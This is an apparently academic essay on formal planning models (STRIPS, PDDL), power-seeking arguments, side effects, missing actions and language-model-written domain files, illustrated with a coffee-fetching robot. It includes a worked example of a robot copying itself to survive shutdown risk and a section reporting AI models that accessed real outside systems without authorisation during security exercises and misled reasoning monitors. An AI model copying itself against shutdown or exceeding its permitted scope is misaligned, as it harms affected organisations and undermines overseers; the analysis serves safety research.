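Critics of the theorems had raised a related objection some years earlier. Suppose an agent can go down to a single final state, or go right and choose among three. With a discount factor near 1, most reward functions favour going right. But somebody could insist that the single final state is a million states that look alike to us, in which case most reward functions would favour going down. The result would then depend on how the analyst chose to define the states.

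Turner once accepted this objection but later rejected it. When developers build an agent, they decide how to encode its observations as states and which commands it can give. These choices and the way the environment responds determine the MDP. The Pac-Man program does not pass the agent an astronomical number of different states for death by ghost, so a model that includes them is wrong about the program. Turner agreed that if the program did distinguish that many endings, optimal agents would tend to run into the ghost.

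Adam Shimi, another AI safety researcher, replied that somebody still has to choose the encoding. A designer could give Pac-Man only three states: the start, death by ghost and living happily ever after. Avoiding the ghost would then keep no more options open than dying. Shimi added that practical needs limit the choice, since an agent with too few states plays badly and one with too many is unwieldy. He thought that encodings that come close to a reasonable balance between the two would probably lead to the same conclusions about power-seeking. Turner responded that which encodings people will use is an empirical question, so a forecaster who is uncertain about them can average over the possibilities.

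Turner's argument holds for predicting what a particular system will do, and the right model for that is the system's own encoding. This is especially clear for planners, because the domain and problem files contain every fact and action the planner can use. But the argument doesn't rebut Thorstad's Dreamland example, which changes the environment rather than redescribing it. It also doesn't help show how an agent affects other people, because the agent's encoding may contain nothing about them.

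Even when everyone agrees on the encoding, POWER can also fail to distinguish between states. Suppose a student writes a blog post about everything they do, nobody reads the blog, and the state includes its contents. Different histories then always lead to different states, so the student's possible futures form a tree. If every point in the tree has the same number of branches and rewards are independent, all states have equal POWER.

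Turner accepted this for a log that keeps recording an agent's choices even if the agent is destroyed. In such a model, most reward functions no longer favour staying alive. He replied that the goals people would want to give an agent rarely depend on a log, and that an agent whose goals don't depend on the log behaves as it did before. This reply is sensible, but like the reply about Dreamland, it makes the prediction depend partly on knowing the agent's goals.

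The level of detail also matters for Tarsney's claim that nearly absolute power would tempt most agents who could get it. He notes that absolute power is arguably impossible if we divide outcomes finely enough. A robot might be able to control with near certainty whether a colleague gets coffee, but not the exact temperature of every sip.

### Goals that survive a finer description

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of their work on human power, Heitzig and Potham (2025) avoid part of this problem by defining a goal as a set of states. They considered using single final states instead, but noted that the resulting goals "would not behave well under world model refinements".

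For example, a person who can get either coffee or tea with certainty can attain two goals and has 1 bit of power. Suppose the modeller adds a fact for the colour of the coffee mug, and the person can choose among four colours. If every final state counts as a separate goal, the person can attain five goals and has log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of power. If the goals are still "coffee in any mug" and "tea", the person still has 1 bit.

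The modeller still has to decide which goals to list, for example that having a blue mug is not a goal in itself. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham require every state to satisfy at least one listed goal. They also adopt a neutrality axiom, under which a person's power depends on how attainable the listed goals are, not on which goals they are. Suppose a list contains forty kinds of coffee and one goal of leaving the building. Somebody who can attain all 41 immediately and with certainty has about 5.36 bits of power. Locking the door removes only 0.04 bits, but closing the coffee bar leaves the person with 0 bits.

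Weighting goals by probability avoids this distortion. If there is a 0.3 probability that someone's next goal will be to leave the building, dividing the coffee goal into forty kinds doesn't change that number. Klassen and colleagues' score for blocked goals allows such weights. But probability alone can be a misleading measure of importance. People rarely need a fire exit, but it matters a great deal when they do, so someone has to decide how much an unlikely but vital goal should count.

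### A coffee plan with no recorded effect on control

STRIPS models can also contain too few facts. Suppose the author of the office model treats fetching the key as a detail of opening the cupboard, like the motor commands that move the robot's arm. The model then has no action for taking the key and no fact recording who holds it. The coffee plan has six steps, and it works because the robot's lower-level software picks up the key along the way.

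Afterwards, the robot has the key and the colleague cannot get into the meeting room. But the model has no fact for who has the key, so having it can't be a precondition of the colleague's action of unlocking the room, and a planner finds that the colleague can still unlock it. The plan's score for blocked goals is therefore 0.1, all of it for the money, instead of 0.4. The planner also can't improve the plan by adding a step that returns the key, because the model has no action for that.

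Running the plan would not reveal the omission, because the robot would still deliver the coffee. If the author had instead forgotten that coffee costs money, the robot would fail at the café and somebody would correct the file. Using a model for its intended task tests the facts the task depends on, but not facts that matter only to other people.

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, argue that the problem may become more common as programs learn planning models from data. When one person writes both the model and the goal, they usually fit together, but someone who states a goal for a learned model may not know what the model contains. The paper lists six situations in which people might leave out something important, illustrated here with the office.

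| Source of the problem | Office example |
|---|---|
| The person doesn't foresee an effect | Nobody remembers that the cupboard key also opens the meeting room |
| The person misunderstands a fact | `key-available` is true even when the key is in the robot's tray |
| The person doesn't know that a fact exists | The model has a fact for access to the meeting room, but it is one of thousands |
| The model has no fact for the effect | Nothing in the model represents who holds the key |
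| The model wrongly rules out the effect | In the data, a spare key was always on the hook |
| The person expects common sense | A new employee asks for coffee and assumes that the robot will put the key back |

A program that scores side effects can help when the model contains the relevant facts but the goal omits them. Klassen and colleagues therefore see a possible advantage in learned models, which may have much larger vocabularies than a person would write by hand. But no score computed from the model can detect an effect that the model leaves out or wrongly rules out.

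People can sometimes make up for facts missing from the model. Klassen and colleagues describe a method by Nguyen and others in which a planner offers several different plans and the user picks one. A user who knows about the meeting room could reject the plan that keeps the key, even if the model contains nothing about the room. This takes time, and it works only if the user thinks of the effect. Klassen and colleagues also urge researchers to build learning programs that record more of an action's effects than the immediate task requires, and to create safety benchmarks for planners. The standard competition problems are written as if the list of facts were complete and the goal included everything people want.

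### Abstractions that break the plan

Leaving out facts can also lead to plans that fail when carried out. Srivastava, Russell and Pinto (2016), in *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, use the example of the blocks world, a standard test problem in which a robot arm stacks blocks on a table. In the usual STRIPS description, the robot can pick up a block if its gripper is empty and nothing is on top of the block. Other blocks may prevent a real arm from reaching it, so a planner can return a valid plan that the robot cannot execute. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the description would suit an infinitely tall robot that picked up blocks with suction or a magnet.

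An omission can also make a solvable problem look unsolvable. Placing a block at a new location moves it only if the gripper is holding it. If a modeller removes the fact that records what the gripper is holding, the most accurate remaining description of placing is that the block may or may not move. No plan in the model is then guaranteed to move the block, even though picking it up and then placing it always works. The simplified model is also no longer Markovian, because the result of placing depends on whether the robot has just picked up the block, which the state no longer records.

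Srivastava and colleagues prove that a modeller can avoid these problems by keeping every predicate that appears in an action's preconditions. If the original model is deterministic, the simplified one is then deterministic and Markovian. This rule allows hardly any simplification of the coffee problem, because nine of the ten fluents (all but `coffee-delivered`) are preconditions of some action.

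But the guarantee covers only the actions in the model. A fact such as `meeting-room-locked` is a precondition of the colleague's action but of none of the robot's. If the model contains only the robot's actions, the modeller can remove this fact and the model will still be sound for fetching coffee. To keep the facts that matter for control, the modeller has to include other people's actions before deciding which facts to drop.

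Abstraction can also hide who chooses an outcome. In another version of the blocks example, the robot can place a block from the left or the right, and its gripper ends up on that side. A simplified description might omit the link between the robot's choice and the gripper's final side. If the modeller then treats the final side as ordinary nondeterminism, the robot appears to have no control over it, and no plan is guaranteed to leave the gripper on the left. Srivastava and colleagues instead use *angelic nondeterminism*, which marks the possible results as ones the agent can choose among.

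This distinction affects estimates of power. In the earlier example of an agent with random goals, the agent tended to stay on only because it could later choose among errands. An abstraction that turns the agent's choices into chance events therefore hides the advantage of staying on.

### One domain for every planning problem

None of these omissions is due to a lack of expressive power in PDDL. Haslum and Corrêa (2024), in *The Universal PDDL Domain*, wrote a single domain file that covers every propositional planning problem, meaning any problem that lists all its facts and actions individually. The domain has only two types of object, actions and propositions, and a single action called `apply`. The problem file contains the preconditions, add lists and delete lists as ordinary facts. For buying coffee, it would include these:

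```
(pre buy-coffee at-cafe)
(pre buy-coffee has-money)
(add buy-coffee has-coffee)
(del buy-coffee has-money)
```

The planner chooses an action object, and `apply` checks that all its preconditions are true, then makes its changes. The coffee errand takes 17 objects and 32 initial facts: 14 for preconditions, 7 for additions, 7 for deletions and 4 for what is true at the start. The plan applies the same seven actions in the same order.

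The universal domain can make files exponentially larger, because the author has to list each combination of robot and café separately. Haslum and Corrêa show that no universal PDDL domain can avoid this. If a domain's predicates take at most k arguments, a problem with m objects has at most about mᵏ facts, so its shortest plan can't be longer than 2^(mᵏ) steps. But some PDDL problems with files of size roughly n log n need plans of 2^(2ⁿ⁻¹) steps. A universal domain needs at least 2^((n−1)/k) objects to represent one of these problems.

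This limit is on the size of the file, not on which facts an author can include. PDDL can represent who holds the key, who may use the meeting room and whether anyone gave permission, but none of these facts are built into the language. This is easy to see in the universal domain, whose only predicates are about actions and propositions in general. The person or program that writes the problem file has to supply everything about keys and rooms.

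### Which resources count

Even when the model contains all the relevant facts, somebody has to decide how much each resource matters. Researchers have mostly done this by hand. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assigned a weight to each region of their Bit Universe, and Klassen and colleagues wrote out the other agents' possible goals for their test problems.

MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark, instead relies on people's annotations of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenarios. According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025), it measures an agent's power by adding up physical energy, money, well-being and social influence over a playthrough, then averaging the result over several playthroughs.

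The sum has no weights, so a unit of money counts as much as a unit of social influence. An agent that gains three units of money therefore scores higher than one that gains two units of influence, but the order would reverse if influence counted double. The formula also omits the agent's goal, so money adds to the score even if nothing the agent wants is for sale. In the coffee problem, by contrast, money matters only because the café charges for coffee.

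Mujtaba and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the annotations from the text of a scenario and a possible choice. The classifiers averaged about 89% accuracy across the attributes, which also included deception and stealing. The researchers then used them to steer agents that had learned to play for points. In ten test games, the original agents acquired 164% as much power as agents that chose at random. When the classifiers and the original policy had equal influence, the agents acquired 96% as much power as the random agents, but their points also fell by nearly half.

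The list of resources matters because an agent that is stopped from gaining one resource apparently remains free to gain most of the others, and it may be equally free to gain one that nobody listed. Agents that could read the true annotations reduced whichever form of power they targeted to between 31% and 64% of the random level, but total power, averaged over agents with different targets, was still 89% of that level.

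The classifiers learned what annotators count as power. They learned it only from fairly clear cases, because the researchers discarded training examples on which the annotators disagreed. The accuracy figure is therefore poor evidence of how well a classifier would handle disputed cases, such as whether a robot that borrows the only key has gained power.

Heitzig and Potham want to avoid listing resources at all, citing the difficulty of compiling a list of fundamental human capabilities. They suggest deriving the goals in their measure from what language models have learned about possible situations and common human goals, which would require general statistics but no data about particular people. Klassen and colleagues likewise suggest learning other agents' possible goals from data. Both ideas are still only proposals. Goals learned this way would probably reflect what people often write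 about, so they might leave out things people take for granted.

### Computing importance from a fixed vocabulary

Once someone has chosen the facts, actions, goals and weights, a program can compute how important a resource is. For example, it can remove the resource from a state and measure how much the score for reachable goals falls. The following results are for the robot with three equally likely errands and a discount factor of 0.9.

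| State | Fact removed | Score before | Score after | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `key-on-hook` | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| At the office with money | `has-key` | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| At the office with money | `has-money` | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| The same, but coffee can go on an office account | `has-money` | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

The robot needs the key at the start but has no use for it once the cupboard is open. For a colleague who may want the meeting room, the key is important all day. The key's importance is therefore determined by the combination of state, agent and list of goals. The program can compute it from the action descriptions, without anyone labelling the key as a resource.

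Removing one resource at a time gives misleading results when resources can replace each other. If the robot has two banknotes and will run only one errand, removing either banknote leaves the score at 0.73, so each appears unimportant, but removing both reduces the score to 0. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what each resource adds over every order in which the robot could acquire them. It gives each banknote half the total, or about 0.36.

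The modeller still has to choose the goals and weights. Some of these choices depend on facts, such as how often colleagues book the meeting room, and others on value judgments, such as how much to protect an exit that people rarely use. A program can show when a disagreement about these choices affects the decision. Suppose everyone accepts that one extra step for the robot is as bad as blocking a goal with a weight of 0.05. Returning the key takes one extra step, so it is worthwhile whenever the meeting room's weight is above 0.05. People who disagree about whether the weight should be 0.1 or 0.3 can still agree that the robot should return the key.

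## Uses and actions that the model does not list

In an old puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that holds two people. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat them. In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, the computer scientist John McCarthy imagined giving this puzzle to somebody who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle neither mentions a bridge nor rules one out. When the person who set the puzzle excludes bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter.

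No planner that works on the usual formal version will make these suggestions. That version describes each situation with three numbers, for the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, and a solution goes from 331 to 000 in eleven crossings. No combination of the three numbers represents somebody on a bridge. The coffee problem has the same limitation, and choosing better goals and weights would not remove it, because these apply only to outcomes that the listed actions can produce.

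### Conditions and effects that nobody wrote down

The solver in McCarthy's story also attacks the official solution because the boat might leak or have no oars. McCarthy's *Circumscription* calls this the qualification problem, meaning that the conditions for an action to succeed seem endless. A rowboat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and a reader can always think of another requirement. In the coffee problem, the robot can buy coffee if it is at the café and has money. A real café also has to be open, have a working machine, and accept the robot's particular banknote.

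McCarthy's proposed remedy was circumscription, in which a program provisionally assumes that the only relevant objects are those whose existence follows from the facts it has been given. An author could give "buy coffee" one extra precondition, that nothing prevents the purchase, and have the program assume this holds unless the facts imply an obstacle. If somebody adds that the café is closed today, the program withdraws the assumption. The drawback, as McCarthy acknowledged, is that the model must include "something that prevents the purchase" as an object.

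People solving a puzzle accept the convention that nothing relevant exists beyond what the text and common sense imply. McCarthy wrote that at a real river, the same assumption is only a conjecture. Classical planning applies the puzzle convention everywhere, so even if a plan is provably correct in the file, it is only a conjecture that it will work in the office. McCarthy (1996) notes that a program can carry out such a plan immediately or look for more facts first.

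Some people had suggested handling the bridge with probabilities. McCarthy replied that we settle on the normal interpretation before bridges occur to us, so we have no list of possibilities to attach probabilities to. POWER and the scores for reachable goals have the same problem, because they give an unlisted outcome no weight, however likely it is.

Effects cause a similar difficulty, the ramification problem, because an action can have indirect consequences that are too numerous to list. When the robot takes the key to the café, the colleague can no longer open the meeting room, and anyone who has booked the room has to wait. PDDL 2.2 helps with derived predicates, which are rules for computing one fact from others. If `has-key` takes a parameter for whoever holds the key, an author can write:

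```
(:derived (can-open-meeting-room ?p - person)
  (or (has-key ?p) (key-on-hook)))
```

When the robot takes the key from its hook, this fact becomes false for the colleague, even though no delete list includes it. The person writing the model still has to think of the rule.

Missing actions are harder to notice than missing conditions, because the robot never fails by ignoring an option. For example, the café might let the robot charge coffee to an office account, or a colleague might pay by phone if the robot asked. The model would need new symbols to represent each of these options.

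| Way of getting coffee | New fluents | New actions | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the money | none | none | 7 |
| Use the office account | `account-open` | charge coffee | 4 |
| Ask a colleague to pay | `colleague-willing`, `colleague-will-pay` | ask colleague, let colleague pay | 5 |

With the original file, a planner returns the seven-step plan as the shortest possible. A validator rejects the other two plans because they contain undefined actions, and it would reject a plan to force the cupboard open for the same reason. The file restricts a robot only if the robot can act solely through the planner and cannot also move its arm in ways the file does not describe.

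### Whether anyone can list the uses of an object

An affordance is a use that an object or situation offers to an agent. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that computer programs cannot discover new affordances and therefore cannot have general intelligence. Their example is an engine block. People build it to propel a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts. The argument has four premises:

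- Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance.
- One use does not follow logically from another.
- A program can work only with the categories it starts with and whatever follows from them.
- A program has no goals of its own, so it cannot tell what is relevant.

A complete list of uses is almost certainly impossible, but a robot that has to open a coconut needs only one that works. It can propose candidates and test them without knowing how many others exist. Roli and colleagues compare their result to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The comparison supports this point, since programs can prove new theorems one at a time even though no program can list every truth of arithmetic.

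The claim that uses don't follow from one another is also true of the engine block. Its use as a paperweight tells us nothing about coconuts. Roli and colleagues accept, however, that a planner could find the second use if its file recorded that the block has hard, sharp corners, that coconuts are breakable, and that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them. In PDDL:

```
(:action crack
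  :parameters (?x ?y - item)
  :precondition (and (breakable ?x) (hard ?y)
                     (has-sharp-corner ?y))
  :effect (opened ?x))
```

The author has listed the properties of objects instead of their uses. In a room with a hundred objects, a single action for opening one object by hitting it against another covers 9,900 pairs, and nobody has to consider each pair. This still doesn't help when a use depends on a property that nobody recorded.

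The premise about categories is the weakest. Roli and colleagues compare a program to a box of Lego bricks, which can be combined in a vast number of ways but only through their standard connections. A person with sticky tape and a cutter can join and cut the bricks in ways that no list of components covers. But a robot arm with a cutter can do this too, and its motor commands can all be listed beforehand even if the things they might accomplish cannot. Roli and colleagues also discuss programs that learn from data, and object that designers choose the variables and the measure of success. But a language model can produce a sentence describing a use that nobody has described before. They would call this recombination, but that makes little difference to somebody worried about what an AI system might do with an object.

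Their better objection is that a robot that experiments can't tell which of its discoveries are useful. A robot trying to open a coconut might bump into the engine block and find that it is hard and sharp, or might push it to the left, with no way to know that only the first event helps. If success requires several such discoveries in a row, the robot has to make all of them by luck. How serious this problem is depends on how the robot searches.

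In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) later put more emphasis on goals, arguing that living things can set their own because they manufacture themselves. In an interview on the Brain Inspired podcast, *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), he still treated the ability to judge which problems are relevant as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI. This might affect whether a machine could choose its own final goals. But instrumental reasoning starts from a goal that is already in place, and a robot told to open a coconut has a standard for what is relevant, regardless of who supplied it.

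### Creating objects during a plan

The smallest fix keeps the list of actions but lets them create new objects. *Planning with Object Creation* (Corrêa, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who is starting a delivery company and wants a planner to work out how many trucks to buy. Standard PDDL requires him to declare every truck beforehand. Ten may be too few, so he declares 1,000. Planners then take months, though the best plan uses only 11 trucks.

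Their extension adds the keyword `:new` to PDDL. Bostrom's program that can copy itself makes a more relevant example than trucks:

```
(:action copy-robot
  :parameters (?r)
  :precondition (robot-on ?r)
  :effect (:new (?c) (and (robot-on ?c) (at-office ?c))))
```

The author no longer has to decide how many robots there could be. In a probabilistic version, a planner could also derive a reason for the robot to copy itself. With a 2% risk of shutdown at each step, one robot has a 0.82 chance of finishing a ten-step task. If it first spends a step copying itself, the chance that at least one of the two finishes is about 0.95, if the shutdowns are independent.

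This freedom makes planning undecidable. Corrêa and colleagues prove this by encoding a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with an unlimited tape, as a planning problem. Whenever the machine moves past the last cell of the tape, an action creates another. Breadth-first search finds a plan if one exists, but may run forever if none does. In ordinary STRIPS, ignoring the delete lists makes reachability easy to compute, but this problem remains undecidable even then.

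Planning becomes decidable again if only a limited number of objects can exist at once, even if the total over time is unlimited. Corrêa and colleagues illustrate this with a reader who has a small bookshelf and donates old books to make room for new ones. The planner can reuse the name of a donated book for the next purchase, so it has only finitely many states to consider.

With its better search method, the planner solved 46 of 75 test problems with object creation and 42 without it. With plain breadth-first search, object creation reduced the number solved from 19 to 11. The better method also tended to create as few objects as possible. In some delivery problems, it found plans of more than 100 steps where 10 would have been enough with more trucks.

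Soutchanski and Liu (2026) combine object creation with numerical variables and incomplete knowledge, which lets a modeler leave unknown details out of the file. In all this work, the new objects are instances of kinds of things the modeler has already described. For example, a planner can buy a truck that nobody declared, but it can use the truck only in the ways the modeler has already written for trucks.

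### Problems that need an unlisted action

Sarathy and Scheutz (2017), in *The MacGyver Test*, define a harder kind of problem, named after a television hero who improvises with everyday objects. In their example, a robot has to tighten a screw without a screwdriver. A nearby coin could turn the screw, but the robot's file allows it to use only tools designed for screws, so it has no plan.

Formally, a MacGyver problem is one whose goal a robot can reach in its *world* but not in its own planning domain. The world contains everything the robot's sensors and motors could let it perceive and do. Solving the problem requires adding states, actions or effects to the domain until ordinary planning can reach the goal.

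Sarathy and Scheutz prove that a program can decide whether a problem is of this kind, though the task is EXPSPACE-complete, or among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. The program in their proof searches both the domain and the world, so it needs a complete, finite description of the world, which the robot doesn't have. If Roli and colleagues are right about uses, nobody else has one either. The definition is useful to a researcher who has built a test world and knows everything in it, but a robot can't use it to tell whether a hidden solution exists.

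Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues (2020), in *SPOTTER*, built a program that looks for the missing action without such a description. They tested it in a simulated grid with two rooms and a locked door between them. A ball blocks the door, and the planning file has no action for moving it out of the way. The program goes through these steps:

1. It searches for a plan to open the door and finds none.
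2. It moves around using low-level commands such as turning and picking things up, and checks after each one whether a plan exists from the new state.
3. Eventually it happens to move the ball aside. The planner now finds a plan: go to the key, pick it up, go to the door and use the key.
4. It regresses the goal through this plan. The resulting sets of facts, such as "the door is not blocked and the agent's hands are free", become subgoals.
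5. For each subgoal, a separate reinforcement learner practises reaching it.
6. The program looks for facts from which a learner reliably succeeds. These become the preconditions of a new action, and the subgoal becomes its effect.

Regression thus partly answers the objection about the coconut robot. The program doesn't need to predict that moving the ball will help, because it can detect the benefit once a plan appears. But it gets no signal until there is a complete plan for reaching the goal. If two obstacles both needed unlisted actions, and chance removed each in one episode out of 100, it would remove both in only about one out of 10,000. The difficulty that Roli and colleagues describe therefore slows this search method but doesn't make success impossible.

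The program ran for 40,000 episodes over three puzzles. Ordinary reinforcement learners needed between 800,000 and a million episodes to settle on good behaviour. In the third puzzle, where the goal was to reach a square in the far room, the program used its new action without further learning. On any single puzzle, however, pure reinforcement learning eventually does better, because dividing a task into subgoals can be inefficient.

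The new actions are hard to read. In a longer run, one learner produced 9,049 different sets of preconditions for the same behaviour, though more general versions later replaced nearly all of them. The actions also lack meaningful names. Sarathy and colleagues describe theirs as moving the ball out of the way, but the program has only a list of facts. Their action is also tied to its setting and would fail if the door moved by one cell.

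Another limitation is that the program treats every fact outside the new action's effects as unknown afterwards. This is justified, since the program has learned only how to reach the subgoal, but it leaves side effects unspecified. If a coffee robot learned an action this way, nobody could compute from the action's description whether a colleague could still get into the meeting room.

### Learning what an action does

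Another approach infers an action's description from observed changes. *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (Lorang, Lu and Scheutz, 2025) compares the facts before and after each change. Facts that changed become effects, and facts that were the same every time become preconditions.

| Attempt | Facts before | New fact |
|---|---|---|
| First | `at-café`, `account-open`, `has-key` | `has-coffee` |
| Second | `at-café`, `account-open`, `cupboard-open` | `has-coffee` |

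`at-café` and `account-open` are the only facts true both times, so the robot infers that they are the preconditions. If it had also carried the key both times, it would have wrongly inferred that it needs the key.

The vocabulary limits what the robot can learn. If the file has no fact for the account, the robot learns only that being at the café is enough to get coffee. It would learn the same action by taking a cup from the counter while nobody was looking. Charging an account and stealing are then the same action in the model, so a checker that reads the trace cannot tell them apart.

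Lorang and colleagues tested their system on a simulated robot arm that puts a can in a bin. They introduced five changes one at a time, such as a locked door in front of the bin or a light that was off. The robot received a reward for following plans built from the actions it had inferred, and otherwise a curiosity reward for reaching states it had predicted badly. It could also generalise from picking up an apple to planning to pick up an orange, even though this might not work.

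Reinforcement learning without planning never succeeded within 500,000 steps. The new system had the highest final success rate in all five situations and adapted fastest in four, although it still needed tens of thousands of steps. It also relied on a detection function, supplied in advance, to turn sensor readings into facts, so, like the program that moved the ball, it can discover new actions but not new kinds of facts.

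### Language models as a source of candidates

A language model can suggest facts and actions that are missing from a file because it has learned from descriptions of many objects and situations. In *PSALM-V* (2025), a language model proposes what actions require and change, and the system refines these proposals through symbolic checks and by trying actions in a simulated environment. The system consistently recovered accurate descriptions, including in environments the agent could only partly observe. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, used alone, never produced a valid domain file.

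Language models can also connect goals and actions that are described in different words. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that its planner solved 98.5% of 134 household tasks in a text-based world. It solved the same share when the goals used words such as "hot" and "clean" while the actions produced "heated" and "washed". An ordinary planner can't reach a goal with this kind of mismatch. However, matching two names for the same fact is easier than inventing a new use.

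Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested unconventional uses directly in *CreativityBench*. They had GPT-5.2 divide 3,816 household objects into parts, describe the parts and propose uses for them. This produced 157,427 uses, about six for each part. Each use consists of an action and three kinds of conditions: what somebody must first do to the object, what the surroundings must provide, and what the action can be applied to. For example, glass can cut a softer material if somebody first breaks the glass to make a sharp edge. These conditions are effectively preconditions, so an author could translate many of the entries into PDDL.

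The collection is an incomplete list of uses, but it illustrates the reply to Roli and colleagues by showing that a program can generate many candidates without a complete list. Nobody tried all the candidates, so their number is not evidence of how many would work.

Choosing the right candidate was much harder. Qian and colleagues built about 14,000 tasks from the collection, each with one intended solution. On average, ten models chose the right object 51% of the time, and both the right object and the right part only 19% of the time. The best model got both right 26% of the time. The models did better when the intended use was common. These scores probably understate the models' ability to find a use that works, because another language model had judged which solution was the most reasonable, and any other workable answer counted as wrong. The models were also older than the strongest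 ones available by late 2026.

The program that moved the ball used trial and error to find an action that its file did not list, and a language model could suggest which actions to try first. An overseer therefore gains little protection by leaving an action out of a description if the system can experiment and observe the results.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, descriptions that left out part of the real situation contributed to several security incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error let the models reach the internet. The instructions also did not state which systems were in scope.

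In planning terms, the test's designers had a model in which no action could affect an outside system, so a plan could be harmless in that model and still do real damage. But this omission does not fully explain what happened. Anthropic reported in July that the AI models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. Its September assessment found that their reasoning was biased towards this conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. In the most serious case, the AI model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, it usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another case, the AI model correctly identified the target as a real company but assumed that the exercise included it.

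Adding the fact `connected-to-internet` to a formal description would therefore have solved only part of the problem. The models also needed to give that fact proper weight and check what they were permitted to do. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done. The harmful steps were instrumental because the models took them to complete an exercise.

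The incidents also show that a missing fact can mislead an overseer. Anthropic tested monitors that look for dangerous behaviour in a model's written reasoning. They would have missed the most serious case, because the model's statements that everything was simulated misled them too. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests. Such cases appear to be rare, since Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

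### Recording an action after its discovery

Once somebody has discovered an action, a planning language can usually record it without difficulty. Roli and colleagues agree that people can always extend a formal model to cover a new case, although they expect the process never to end. In the universal PDDL domain of Haslum and Corrêa, using the office account takes only a few extra lines in the problem file:

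```
(pre charge-coffee at-cafe)
(pre charge-coffee account-open)
(add charge-coffee has-coffee)
```

The author also declares the new action and proposition as objects and marks the account as open at the start. A planner then finds the four-step plan, a validator accepts it, and regression shows why the robot needs the account.

A plan can include the discovery itself, as a step such as "discover that the office has an account" with its particular effects, only if the file already describes what the account makes possible. An author who can describe that has already made the discovery. An author can instead write a general action, "explore", with an uncertain result, and can also write down the search procedure exactly, as Sarathy and colleagues did. But neither lets anyone derive from the old file which action the robot will find.

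A planner can derive a reason to explore. Suppose exploring takes six steps and has a 50% chance of revealing a way to save three steps on every coffee. Exploring then reduces the expected total number of steps if the robot expects to fetch more than four coffees. Looking for new actions is therefore an instrumental subgoal like fetching money, and it could serve many errands. But McCarthy's objection applies to the 50% figure, because an author who has not thought of the possible discoveries has little basis for estimating their probability or value.

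This is difficult for an overseer because a use is usually recorded only after it first happens. Anthropic's pre-release tests now cover the specific situations in these incidents. Previously, Anthropic had never tested a model on a security exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope.

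## What a checker learns from traces written by language models

In the coffee example, a person wrote the planning file and wanted it to be accurate. Someone overseeing a modern AI system is more likely to read files and plans by a language model, perhaps the same model whose behaviour is in question. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, describe a system that turns an ordinary request into a plan without human help:

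1. A language model reads the request and lists the agents, goals and constraints.
2. It uses this list to write a PDDL domain and problem.
3. An ordinary planner searches for a plan.
4. VAL, a widely used validator, looks for errors, and language models use its error messages to repair the files. The system has a budget of four rounds.
5. A language model translates the final plan back into ordinary language.

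In a simpler arrangement, the language model writes the plan itself and the validator checks it. Either arrangement can fail in four different ways.

| Failure | Coffee example | Validator's response |
|---|---|---|
| The file has invalid syntax | An action uses `has-cash`, which the file never declares | Error |
| The robot cannot execute the plan | The robot goes to buy coffee without money | Error at the purchase |
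| The file is valid but describes the wrong situation | The file omits the fact that coffee costs money | Accepts |
| The trace is correct but did not guide the behaviour | The robot chose its actions in some other way | Accepts |

*Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) lists three kinds of fault that VAL can report in a plan: an action with unmet preconditions, an action with invalid parameters, and a failure to reach the goal. All three are mismatches between the plan and the file. VAL has no information about the real office or how the robot chose its actions.

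### How well language models write domain files

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Text2World*, tested whether language models can write a domain file from a description. They collected 1,801 PDDL files from public sources and, after filtering and checking, had 103 domains with descriptions in ordinary language. Each description briefly explains the predicates and actions but leaves out the preconditions and effects. For the coffee errand, a model would read that "buy coffee" lets the robot get coffee at a café, and would have to work out that the robot needs money and no longer has it afterwards.

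The researchers checked whether standard tools accepted each file and measured how closely its text resembled a reference file. They also scored the preconditions and effects against the reference, deducting points for missing or extra ones. These are some of the results, in per cent.

| Model | Valid files | Similarity of text | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3 | 84.3 | 57.6 | 58.8 |
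| DeepSeek-R1, after three corrections | 89.1 | 84.0 | 65.0 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.4 | 84.5 | 49.3 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o, after three corrections | 75.2 | 84.1 | 56.4 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 83.6 | 0 | 0 |

Llama's files were almost as similar to the references as DeepSeek-R1's, but none of Llama's were valid. *Agent2World* (2025) reports the same pattern on this benchmark. Of the methods it compares, writing the file directly produced the most similar text (82.8%), but only 45.5% of the files were valid. So an overseer learns very little from skimming a domain file and finding that it looks right.

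Syntax error messages in the correction rounds helped the models produce more valid files, but the additional files seem to have been less accurate than the rest. Invalid files score 0 for their preconditions, which implies that DeepSeek-R1's valid files averaged about 80% before the corrections and about 73% after them. Repairing the syntax can turn a file that a parser would reject into one that describes the wrong situation.

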